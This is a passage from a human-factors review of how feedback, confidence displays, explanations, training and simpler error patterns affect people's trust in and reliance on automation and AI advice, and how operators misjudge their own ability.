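Overestimation is common but far from universal. In the study by He and colleagues, 101 of the 249 people overestimated their scores. Among the 63 highest scorers, 35 underestimated themselves, though good luck would explain some of these cases. In van Maanen's experiment, where students saw the correct answer every time, they underestimated themselves on average. This underestimation shrank with practice and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero by the second block, but the students continued to underestimate the aid.

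Whether people overestimate or underestimate their ability can depend on how and when a researcher asks. Van Maanen cites two studies by May from the late 1980s, in which people were overconfident by 9 per cent when they rated each answer as they gave it, and underconfident by 9 per cent when they estimated their performance after a whole block. One explanation is that people who have just answered a question have their reasons for the answer in mind, whereas at the end of a block they think about how hard the task was or how often they had been wrong.

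An operator's decision to overrule a machine on one case resembles rating a single answer, while the decision to leave it on for a whole shift resembles estimating performance over a block of answers. If May's result carries over, the same operator could be too willing to switch the automation on and too quick to overrule it once it is running.

Underestimating one's own ability can also increase errors. An inspector who gets 90 per cent of cases right but believes she gets 80 will hand the work to a machine that gets 85, and errors will rise from 10 to 15 in every 100. She may also check the machine's work less, because someone who doubts her own judgement has less reason to look for errors. Koch describes a survey of 319 office workers and other professionals in which those with more confidence in their own abilities said they put more effort into evaluating and steering what AI systems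 produced. These are self-reports, so they don't show that the more confident workers caught more errors.

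## Correcting beliefs about the automation

Lee and See end their review by tentatively advising designers to show operators how the automation has performed and in which situations, reveal how it works, simplify it, explain its purpose, and train operators on how reliable to expect it to be. The goal is appropriate trust, which may mean less trust than operators have now.

Researchers who test this advice can measure its effect on people's stated trust, their expectations or their behaviour. Suppose a radiologist who expected a program to read 75 per cent of scans correctly learns that it reads 90 per cent correctly. She may rate her trust in it at 6 out of 7 instead of 5, expect it to be right on 90 of the next 100 scans, or accept its reading more often when it disagrees with hers. The third premise is about expectations, but most experiments have measured stated trust or behaviour, and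 neither reliably predicts the other. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted, with an AI system's advice, whether university students would graduate or drop out. Their trust ratings correlated only .25 with how often they agreed with the system.

### Showing whether the automation was right

The simplest method is to tell operators after each use whether the automation was right. This should correct their estimate of how often it is right and, if they notice a pattern, their beliefs about where it fails.

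Earlier research suggested that people's trust in a system depends on its accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 study by Yu and colleagues in which people's trust grew with experience if a system was right at least 70 per cent of the time, and fell if it was right less often. The paper also cites Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), who found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed each affected trust more than the confidence displayed for each prediction.

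Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, expected feedback to make trust follow reliability. Their 80 participants did the same kind of colour-judging task as in the earlier study by Holland and colleagues, and the automation's accuracy again went from chance to perfect or from perfect to chance. This time participants saw the right answer after each of the 300 images. Their trust still depended on the automation's initial reliability and did not follow the later changes.

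People's scores rose and fell with the automation's accuracy, which Holland and Neyedli interpret as a sign of complacency. But scores would do this whether or not people were complacent. Someone who would get 60 per cent right alone and accepts the automation's answer on a random half of the images will score 55 per cent when the automation is right half the time and 80 per cent when it is always right. Scores would also rise if people relied on the automation more as it became more accurate. Because participants didn't answer before seeing the recommendation, we can't tell from the experiment how often the recommendation changed their minds.

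As in the earlier study, the trust question may also have been too general. A person could easily lower her estimate of how often the system is right from 80 to 70 per cent and still agree that she can trust it. In a study by Strickland and colleagues, students who classified ships also received feedback every time, and their estimates of how likely the aid was to be right did follow its reliability, though with a delay. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

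People report less trust in a system when it is bad enough. In the experiments by Nizri and colleagues, one group saw plausible predictions followed by random outcomes. After 20 cases each, this group had the lowest average trust of five groups. They also followed the predictions less closely in their decisions than people who saw similar predictions with real outcomes. Participants had to recall each prediction and outcome before rating their trust, which probably made the feedback harder to ignore than it would be at work.

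Feedback can also affect behaviour when mistakes carry a penalty. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. On some questions, an AI teammate could answer without consulting anyone, and a wrong answer stopped the whole team from answering. Teams could prevent this by muting the AI for the rest of the game.

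An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. The researchers estimated how each team would have scored without muting, and found that muting had gained points for eight of the nine teams. Those eight achieved 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The players learned which AI teammates to mute but seldom muted them at the right time. Across all teams, 73 per cent of the decisions to mute came too late, when the AI could already have lost the team points, and 18 per cent came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a game of 20.

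### Showing how sure the automation is

Feedback arrives after the decision, and a record of past performance is an average over many cases. If the automation instead displays a confidence level for each answer, operators can decide when to rely on it. This should improve the resolution of their mental model.

In a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 flight instructors flew a simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates estimated the aid's accuracy better and had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

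The usefulness of a display of this kind depends on how well its scores are *calibrated*. A score is calibrated when the event happens as often as the score predicts. Suppose a weather model gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on 100 days, and it rains on 70 of them. The model is overconfident, and a calibrated score for those days would be 70 per cent. Someone who cancels a picnic whenever the chance of rain is above 80 per cent would cancel on all 100 days with the original score and on none with the calibrated one.

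Calibrated scores can still lack resolution, as when a model always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain in a place where it rains every other day.

Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibration affects what people do. They trained one neural network to predict rain and another to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. They then calibrated the networks' scores by adjusting them to match how often the events happened. The average gap between score and frequency fell from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 to under 1 for loans. In the rain experiment, 150 people said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 people played loan officers.

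Calibration made no significant difference to people's trust in the model or to the correlation between its scores and their decisions. Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated scores using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risks. In this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. With the researchers' parameter values, 90 per cent feels like about 79, and 10 per cent like about 17. To compensate, they showed people more extreme numbers than the calibrated ones. People's decisions then corresponded more closely to the scores, but their stated trust still didn't change.

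Nizri and colleagues conclude that calibration alone is not enough to align people's decisions with a model's predictions. However, correlation is a poor way to detect calibration's benefit. Suppose a model scores three days at 90, 60 and 30 per cent, and someone rates her likelihood of cancelling at 5, 3 and 1. After calibration, the scores are 70, 50 and 30 per cent, and her ratings are 4, 3 and 2. She is now less likely to cancel on the first day, as she should be, but the correlation is perfect both times. The experiment therefore does not show whether calibrated scores led to better decisions. It also does not show whether the more extreme numbers, which are deliberately no longer calibrated, did so.

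Even accurate confidence scores may not help if people have nothing to add. In a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, summarised by Nizri and colleagues, showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with the model. Improvement also depends on whether the person knows things that make up for the model's errors. A radiologist who sees a program's low confidence score for a blurred scan gains little if she can't read the scan herself.

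More recent results for confidence scores are also mixed. In the quiz tournament, players saw their AI teammates' confidence on questions that the team answered together. When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was little better than chance as a guide to who was right. On one question, one AI teammate was 93 per cent confident that the answer was carbon, while another was 87 per cent confident that it was nitrogen, the correct answer. The team had already said nitrogen and kept its answer.

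*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed display, which showed the AI's probability for every possible answer. The 100 participants had to find the missing piece of a visual pattern, in puzzles chosen so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People without AI got 24.6 per cent right. Those who saw the probabilities got 60.5 per cent right, the highest score of any group, but not significantly higher than that of people who saw only the AI's answer.

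### Telling people about known limits

Operators can also learn about a system's weaknesses before they use it. In a study by Wickens and colleagues (2000), which Lee and See describe, pilots used a display that predicted where other aircraft would go. Knowing that the predictions were not completely reliable helped pilots calibrate their trust and divide their attention appropriately between them and the raw data.

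In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested more specific warnings on 418 people in the UK without medical training. They showed each person 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with an AI system's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable this prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced it.

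One group saw no examples of the system's predictions beforehand. A second group saw examples of confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

This warning affected how people rated individual predictions, compared with people who saw no examples, but it did not reliably affect their trust in the system as a whole. Its effect on calibration was also inconsistent. For people's estimates of accuracy, the effect appeared in four of the six comparisons with different measures of the system's performance. It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident.

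The researchers also found no sign that participants became better calibrated over the 15 cases, although they could not fit a reliable statistical model of this. Participants would have struggled to improve because they never learned which predictions were right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. On average, the set of pictures explained about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between people's trust ratings for individual predictions and the system's performance, while the introduction explained about 3 per cent. Much of this difference could come from how the gap is calculated, since the system's performance varies with the set of pictures. Someone who rates every prediction at 70 is 10 points off if the system gets 60 per cent of her pictures right, and perfectly calibrated if it gets 70 per cent right,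 even if she hasn't looked at any of them. The set of pictures explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves.

The study gives little evidence that a single warning before people start using a system can correct their beliefs about it. It collected only ratings, so it did not test whether people relied on the system differently. The earlier road study also suggests that a warning's effect may fade, because drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered.

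### Explaining an answer

An explanation shows how a system reached its answer or why the answer is supposed to be right. It should give people more accurate beliefs about how the system works and help them notice when its reasoning is wrong. But an explanation that is merely persuasive could make them trust a wrong answer more.

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a map of the parts of the picture that influenced the AI. They could revise their answer each time.

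| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence in the answer (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but did not make them more confident. Adding the explanation raised their confidence with no further gain in accuracy, even though the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time.

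Written explanations worked much better in a later experiment, in which 80 people answered logic questions from law school admission tests. The AI was right on six out of ten questions for every participant.

| What people saw | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
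| With an explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With an explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people both accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, whereas simple persuasion would have made them accept more wrong answers too. The group that saw these explanations was the only one to do better than the AI alone. However, each group had only 20 people, and even those given the best explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

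An explanation of a logic question is an argument that readers can check against the text, whereas a written description of a visual pattern may be harder to check. This could explain the different results, although the AI systems also differed. Because readers could check the arguments, the explanations may have helped them find the answers themselves without changing their beliefs about the AI, such as how often it is right. The groups' trust ratings for the different kinds of support did not differ significantly.

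Spillner and colleagues found that explaining an AI's predictions had no significant effect on reliance. Each explanation listed the three facts about a student that best fitted the prediction, such as grades or tuition debt. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's rated their trust at 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Those who saw the AI's prediction immediately rated it at 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. The explanations came from a simple rule and the researchers chose the AI's errors at random, so nobody could have used the explanations to learn where the AI was likely to fail. The study therefore provides little evidence about explanations that reveal real weaknesses.

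The content of an explanation therefore matters. In the quiz tournament, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often. But players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right.

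### Training people on when and why it fails

Training can teach operators which conditions cause automation to fail before they encounter those conditions at work. Lee and See cite research by Anthony Masalonis (2000) on air traffic controllers, whose decision aids were more reliable in some situations than in others. Training helped the controllers trust the aids more appropriately.

Lee and See report that people still rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small, unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large, constant one. This is sensible, because it is easier to correct for a scale that always reads two kilograms too high than for one that is wrong by up to half a kilogram in either direction. Training could therefore reduce disuse as well as misuse, because an operator who knows why a machine fails has less reason to reject it after a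 failure.

Training also has to cover the right failures. An officer who had learned to respond to a GPS alarm would not have been safer on the *Royal Majesty*, where nobody noticed the alarm. He would have needed to learn that the receiver could keep showing a position after losing its satellite signals. Designers can teach operators about failures of this kind because they understand the mechanism, but they can't do so for a system whose errors they can't predict.

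### Making errors easier to learn

Designers can make a system's errors follow a simpler pattern instead of improving what people know about them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between cases a system gets right and cases it gets wrong its *error boundary*. They argue that a boundary is easier to learn if few conditions describe it and it has few exceptions. "It fails on young patients with low blood pressure" is easier to learn than a rule that also includes older patients with high blood pressure. The first rule becomes harder to learn if the system sometimes gets those young patients right.

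They tested this with a game in which an AI system called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computed the right one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for using the button. The players had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

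If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right about an object, the average payoff for accepting its answer is

*4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents*

Accepting therefore pays only if Marvin is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. If Marvin is right about exactly 80 per cent of objects, a player who knows only this can't expect to earn anything, while a player who knows exactly which objects Marvin gets wrong will earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

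Players learned from experience, and their choices moved closer to the best possible ones during the game. Marvin was wrong about all small circles, but one player learned this one color at a time. She first learned to reject its answers on small red circles but kept accepting them on small blue ones and lost money. She then learned about the blue circles separately and made another mistake on a red one before she began to treat all small circles the same. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds.

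Players earned more when one combination of features, such as red squares, described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. Bansal and colleagues also report that rules without exceptions were easier to learn.

Learning was easier in the game than it would be in most jobs, because players saw the result of every decision immediately. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove people who weren't trying, but this may have removed some who tried to learn the rule and failed.

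Lee and See had already suggested that simpler automation might be better than more capable automation if operators understand it better. Imagine an operator who gets 80 per cent of all cases right alone and can choose between two programs. The first gets 90 per cent right, but its errors are unpredictable, so the best she can do is accept every answer and score 90. The second gets only 85 per cent right, but all its errors occur at night, and it gets every night case wrong. If she handles those cases herself, she will score

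*85 + (0.80 × 15) = 97 per cent*

She will score 7 points higher with the less accurate program if she learns the rule. Otherwise she will score 85, which is lower than her score with the first program. Real errors seldom follow such a simple rule, and a designer can't always make them simpler without adding many more. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people.

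The benefit can also disappear when the program changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should keep updates compatible with what users have learned to expect. Suppose an update to the second program raises its accuracy from 85 to 92 per cent by getting most night cases right, but introduces errors during the day. The operator may go on handling every night case herself. If 5 of the program's 8 errors in every 100 cases occur during the day, she will accept those 5 and make 3 of her own at night. Her score will fall from 97 to 92 per cent, even though the program has become more accurate.

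### Which methods change trust, estimates and behaviour

| Method | Stated trust | Estimated accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on results | Fell for a worthless system, but did not follow gradual changes | Followed reliability with a delay | Quiz teams muted inaccurate AI teammates, usually too late |
| Confidence for each case | Calibrating the scores had no effect | Improved among pilots | Pilots did better, but probabilities did not significantly help people solve puzzles |
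| Warnings about limits | Changed for single predictions, but not reliably for the system | Changed for single predictions, inconsistently | Helped pilots divide their attention |
| Explanations | Effect depended on when people saw the AI's prediction | Not measured | Helped with logic questions, but not with visual puzzles or predictions about students |
| Training on failures | Became more appropriate among air traffic controllers | Not reported | People used faulty automation when they knew the fault |
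| Simpler errors | Not measured | Not measured directly | Players made better choices about when to accept advice |

General trust is the hardest of the three to change, so a designer who tests a display only with a trust questionnaire might reject one that works. More specific questions are more sensitive. When Ventura and colleagues asked about individual predictions, people's trust and their estimates of accuracy correlated at .87, so people were treating the two as almost the same question. Steyvers and colleagues had found that people's estimates for individual answers depended on a language model's stated confidence.

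The third premise is best supported by studies in which people received information about particular cases or saw results repeatedly. The pilots with the icing aid and the students who classified ships formed better estimates of what the automation could do. The newer studies of AI systems are harder to interpret because they seldom measured what people believed about the AI. Cohen and colleagues improved people's decisions on logic questions without asking how accurate they thought the AI was. Ventura and colleagues did ask for estimates of accuracy, but didn't give people any decisions to make.

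## Correcting operators' beliefs about themselves

An operator can know how accurate a machine is and still wrongly overrule it, because she compares its accuracy with what she believes her own to be. In the first visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people knew that the AI was right about three times in four. They still got only about half the puzzles right after seeing its answers, so they must often have kept wrong answers of their own.

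How sure they felt of that answer made a large difference. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI were 42 per cent lower. If people with a confidence of 3 gave way half the time, people with a confidence of 5 would give way only a quarter of the time. (The analysis was exploratory, and some of this firmness was sensible if people felt surer when they were right.)

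Telling people more about the machine doesn't seem to correct their beliefs about their own ability. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, had 94 people predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Some saw how confident the AI was in each prediction and some did not. The two groups' confidence in their own predictions matched their accuracy about equally well. As the comparison rule shows, correcting only the belief about the machine can even worsen the choice of whether to rely on it.

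### A tutorial that showed people their mistakes

He et al. tried to correct people's self-assessment with a short tutorial. Participants answered six logic questions, then four, then another six, with AI advice throughout. For about half of them, the middle four were the tutorial. Anyone whose final answer was wrong saw the right one, with a human-written explanation of why it was right and theirs was wrong. The other half answered the same four questions without learning their results. After each set of six, everyone estimated how many they had got right.

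Of the people who took the tutorial, 87 had misjudged their first score. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after it. Their stated trust in the AI stayed at about 3.0 out of 5. How their answers changed depended on whether they had overestimated or underestimated themselves.

| | Overestimators, before | After | Underestimators, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
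| Final answers correct | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

The overestimators improved on all three measures, though none of the gains met the study's strict threshold for significance. The underestimators got clearly worse. He and colleagues suggest that people who learned they were better than they had thought may have concluded that they were also better than the AI. Alternatively, the AI's mistakes may have discouraged them from relying on it. It was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions but on only one in three of the others, so the tutorial made it look less accurate than it was.

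Luck could produce much of this pattern even if the tutorial had no effect. In the imaginary group described earlier, everyone has a two-in-three chance on each question and expects to get four out of six. Those who misjudge their first score will be off by an average of 1.31 questions. On the next six questions they will be off by only 0.88, although they have learned nothing, because some of them will now score exactly four. That improvement of 0.43 is most of the 0.53 improvement in the study. The scores of the imaginary underestimators will fall by 21 points, compared with 18 in the study.

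Comparing people who took the tutorial with people who did not can rule this out. He and colleagues compared the two groups' accuracy and reliance over the last six questions and found no significant effect of the tutorial. They think the benefit to overestimators and the harm to underestimators cancelled out. That is possible, but the tutorial may also have done very little.

They also report that, among overestimators, changes in self-assessment account for 59 per cent of the improvement in accuracy. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because they calculate self-assessment by subtracting a person's score from her estimate. If someone estimates her score at four both times and her actual score rises from two to four, both her self-assessment and her accuracy will improve even though her estimate hasn't changed.

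Four questions are too few to tell a person much about her ability. Someone who gets two-thirds of such questions right has a one-in-five chance of getting all four right and a one-in-nine chance of getting no more than one. A perfect score could leave her overconfident and a low one could discourage her, even though her ability is the same in both cases.

### Estimating a person's chance of being right on each case

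Even a perfect tutorial would tell an operator only her average accuracy, but she has to decide whether to trust her judgement on each case. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried to calculate a person's chance of being right on each case. They did not rely on people's stated confidence because, in a small preliminary study, it was not reliably related to accuracy.

The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours. The method has four steps:

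1. The participant judges 20 cases without help.
2. A program works out a set of if-then rules that reproduces her answers, such as "if married and educated for more than 13 years, then above $50,000".
3. She edits any rules that don't match how she thinks she decides.
4. For each new case, the program finds the ten most similar cases with known answers. It uses her rules to predict what she would have said about each one, and checks whether that would have been right.

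She never has to judge those ten cases herself. The program then averages the ten results, giving less weight to cases that are less similar:

*estimate = average of [w × result + (1 − w) × 0.5], where w = 2 ÷ (2 + distance)*

The result is 1 if her predicted answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A past case identical to the new one has a distance of 0 and counts in full, while a very different one counts as little more than a coin toss. Suppose her rules give the right answer for eight of the ten. If all ten are at a distance of 0.5, each has a weight of 0.8 and the estimate is 74 per cent. If they are at a distance of 2, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 65 per cent. An AI that is 70 per cent confident would be the better choice only in the second situation.

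In a test with 30 people, the edited rules predicted about 81 per cent of their answers to new cases. When only the person or only the AI was right, Ma and colleagues' method picked the right one 76 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a simpler rule that chose the AI whenever its confidence was above 70 per cent.

The main experiment compared five ways of working. Its 289 participants each judged 20 cases, and the AI was right on 70 per cent of them.

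| What people saw | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer, with both estimates side by side | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer at once if it had the higher estimate, otherwise only after they had given their own | 76.7% |
| The AI's answer only if it had the higher estimate, with an explanation of its reasoning in every case | 75.4% |

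Changing the order was the only method that did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence, and with it people got about one more answer in 20 right. The other two narrowly missed significance. People in these groups tended to follow the AI less often when it was wrong, which seems to explain the improvement. But when the AI's answer was withheld, people also lost the benefit of its correct advice.

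Only one of the three new methods, the side-by-side display, shows people how good they are. The other two steer people's behaviour and can work even on those who are still completely wrong about their own ability. The one clearly significant gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that design can correct operators' beliefs.

Many people were also unconvinced by the display. Of the 59 who saw it, 19 said they went with whichever estimate was higher, but 15 said they ignored the numbers and 14 doubted that a program could judge their ability, one of whom called the estimate "just a guess". Their doubts may have been justified, given how often the method picked the wrong party in the earlier test. Ma and colleagues warn that a doctor could become falsely confident in a diagnosis if the program overestimated her ability.

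### Considering the opposite, betting and feedback

Ma and colleagues (2024) let people estimate their own chance of being right and tried to make those estimates more accurate. In their second experiment, 241 people predicted incomes without any AI and said how sure they were of each answer, from 50 to 100 per cent. They compared three methods with a control group that simply gave its answers.

Before stating their confidence, people who *considered the opposite* had to say which facts favoured the other answer and why they might be wrong. People who *bet* could stake up to ten coins on each answer. People who received *feedback* first worked through 20 practice cases. After each case they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence. They then judged the 20 scored cases without feedback.

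The measure of success was *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, a researcher groups a person's answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of ten answers and gets seven right, and 60 per cent sure of another ten and gets six right. The gaps are 20 points and 0, so her calibration error is 10 points.

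Feedback and considering the opposite both reduced this error compared with the control group. Betting did not, perhaps because the stakes were low (ten coins were worth five cents). All three methods made people's predictions more accurate, which Ma and colleagues attribute to more careful thinking.

People found considering the opposite more complex and mentally demanding than the other methods, and tended to like it less. Feedback was no less pleasant than having no help, but it required people to work through 20 extra cases. The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members were more convinced that their confidence was appropriate than people who had considered the opposite or received feedback. Operators who need this kind of help may therefore be the least likely to ask for it.

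A person can also have a low calibration error without knowing which of her answers are wrong. Someone who gets 14 out of 20 right and states her confidence as 70 per cent every time has a calibration error of zero but no resolution. Telling people their average accuracy could teach them to report that average for every answer.

The third experiment, with 117 people, provides some evidence that feedback does more. Everyone had an AI that displayed its confidence, and about half had first gone through the feedback session. Those who had were better calibrated, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. They did not follow the AI significantly more or less often overall, so they seem to have relied on it about as much but at better moments.

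Ma and colleagues also report that feedback improved people's accuracy and reduced under-reliance, though not over-reliance. But the feedback group had practised on 20 cases with the right answers, so its members may have become better at guessing incomes. That would also reduce under-reliance, which the researchers measure as how often people end up wrong when the AI is right. A fairer comparison group would have had the same 20 cases and answers, but no information about their confidence.

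### Does more self-confidence make people check the AI?

People can only accept or reject an income prediction, but they can keep parts of a language model's plan and fix the rest. It would be useful to know whether people who believe in their own ability check such work more carefully. If they do, correcting an operator who underestimates her ability would help her catch errors as well as decide when to ask for help.

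In the first event-planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people who were less confident in themselves requested advice more often and stayed closer to its wording. The researchers had removed a step from the AI's plan, and they treated its inclusion in a person's final plan as a sign of checking. The step appeared in 15 per cent of plans by people who had requested advice and 30 per cent of plans by those who had not. Neither people's confidence in themselves nor their confidence in the AI predicted whether they included it.

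Colombatto and colleagues conclude that confidence did not lead to more verification, and contrast this with the survey in which more confident professionals reported putting more effort into evaluating AI output. But their second experiment, in which they removed three steps, complicates this conclusion, because people who had started out more confident in themselves included more of the missing steps.

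However, this was equally true of people who received no advice and so had nothing to check. The most likely explanation is that confident planners were somewhat better at planning and thought of the steps themselves. To find out whether confidence leads to checking, a researcher would have to record the checking itself, for example by logging which parts of a plan people reread or look up. For now, there is little reason to expect that raising operators' self-confidence will make them more vigilant.

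The second experiment also tested whether a change in self-confidence lasts. Receiving advice made people more confident about the event they had just planned, but it did not affect their confidence when they later planned a different event alone. This eases the concern that AI inflates people's opinion of themselves, but it also suggests that correcting an operator's self-confidence on one task might not carry over to the next. Neither He and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested their methods on a second kind of task.

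### Obstacles in real work

Feedback, tutorials and per-case estimates all require cases with known answers. These are easy to find when the task is to predict incomes in an old survey, but harder when a decision's outcome isn't known for years. An employer could mix old cases into an operator's normal work, but the operator would then have less time for new ones. Considering the opposite doesn't require known answers, so it can be used wherever people have time to think. Ma and colleagues advise against it for quick decisions.

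Even when the correct answers are known, a score from a short test is imprecise. An operator who gets 14 of 20 cases right has an estimated accuracy of 70 per cent, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Dividing the cases among five levels of confidence, as the feedback chart did, leaves an average of four per level, which makes the estimate for each level even less precise.

An operator's score, even if accurate at first, will also go out of date. Practice may improve the operator's judgement, as it probably did during the feedback session, and long periods of leaving the work to automation may weaken it. The rules that Ma and colleagues infer from 20 answers would have the same problem, since they describe how a person made decisions on the day she answered.

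An operator also can't tell from an average how she will do on the next case. The per-case method is meant to solve this, but if no past case resembles the new one, the formula moves the estimate towards 50 per cent whatever the person's skill. An AI with a confidence of 70 per cent would then look like the better choice, even if an experienced operator would handle the case well.

Finally, people may not want anyone to collect this information. The participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers on the internet, and a poor score had no effect on their careers. But if a record shows a radiologist which scans she misreads, her employer could also use it to decide whom to promote or dismiss. She would then have a reason to avoid difficult scans, or to state less confidence than she feels so that her mistakes look less serious. The record would no longer measure what she believes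 or what she can do. This is speculation, but a designer would have to decide who sees the scores before asking operators to trust the scores.

### Weaker evidence than for beliefs about the machine

Design can make people's self-confidence more accurate, at least briefly. The best evidence comes from two randomized comparisons by Ma and colleagues, in which feedback on practice cases improved calibration. Van Maanen's number-prediction experiment also supports this, since students who saw the correct answer every time gradually stopped underestimating themselves.

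Research on beliefs about the machine is broader, including pilots and air traffic controllers, displays as well as training, and tasks from detecting ice to classifying ships. The experiments on self-confidence mostly used online volunteers in single sessions, with tasks involving incomes and logic questions. Their one advantage over much of the newer work on AI systems is that several measured the belief they were trying to change and compared it with a score.

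No experiment has yet corrected each belief separately and both together. The closest is the third experiment by Ma and colleagues, but all its participants could see the AI's confidence, so the results can't show what feedback about oneself achieves without that information. Four groups would be enough, with participants learning about the machine, themselves, both or neither. The comparison rule predicts that learning about only one could leave some people worse off than learning about neither, but nobody has tested this directly.

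## When operators know which option is better and still choose the worse

Correcting an operator's beliefs helps only if she acts on the corrected beliefs. Moes and colleagues (1999) had college students work through 200 trials and then told them that an automated aid had made half as many errors as they had. Still, 67 per cent chose to ignore the aid's decisions. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) cite this result in *A Framework of Automation Use*, along with their own experiments, in which 81 per cent of students who learned that their aid far outperformed them still relied on themselves. If these students believed the feedback, this evidence counts against the fourth premise, because more accurate beliefs did not lead most of them to use the better option.

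### Recognition, appraisal and intent errors

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, divide bad choices by their cause. An operator makes a *recognition error* when she doesn't realise that she has both a manual and an automated option. For example, a radiologist may not have noticed that her hospital's program can read chest scans as well as hand scans. An operator makes an *appraisal error* when she misjudges the options, and an *intent error* when she knowingly picks the worse one. Beck and colleagues at first called this last type an "action error".

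A notice on the screen could prevent a recognition error, and accurate figures could prevent an appraisal error. Neither helps with an intent error, because the operator already believes the information they would provide.

The comparison rule can accommodate intent errors with one more term. Let *c* be the advantage that an operator demands before she hands over the work. She then uses the automation when

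*T − S > c*

Someone who cares only about accuracy has a *c* of zero. An operator whose *c* is 15 points will work by hand when the machine is 10 points better than she is, even if her beliefs about her own ability and the machine's are both accurate. A tired inspector may have a negative *c* and leave the work to a machine that he knows is worse than he is, so intent errors can lead to misuse as well as disuse.

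### Feedback and scenario training

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tried to separate appraisal errors from intent errors in *Automation Usage Decisions* (2007). Operators completed 200 training trials of a target detection task and later chose whether to rely on themselves or on a machine. Those paired with the better machine made about twice as many errors as it did, so relying on themselves was the worse choice.

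The researchers tested two interventions. One was feedback on how many errors the operators and the machine had made. The other was *scenario training*, which taught operators how an optimal decision maker reasons when choosing between operator and machine. Disuse fell from 84 per cent with neither intervention to 55 per cent with feedback alone and 29 per cent with both.

Feedback should remove appraisal errors, so any remaining disuse should come from intent errors. On this reading, appraisal errors account for 29 of the original 84 points and intent errors for the other 55. Scenario training removed 26 of those 55. It teaches people how to use the error counts without adding to what they know about their own accuracy or the automation's.

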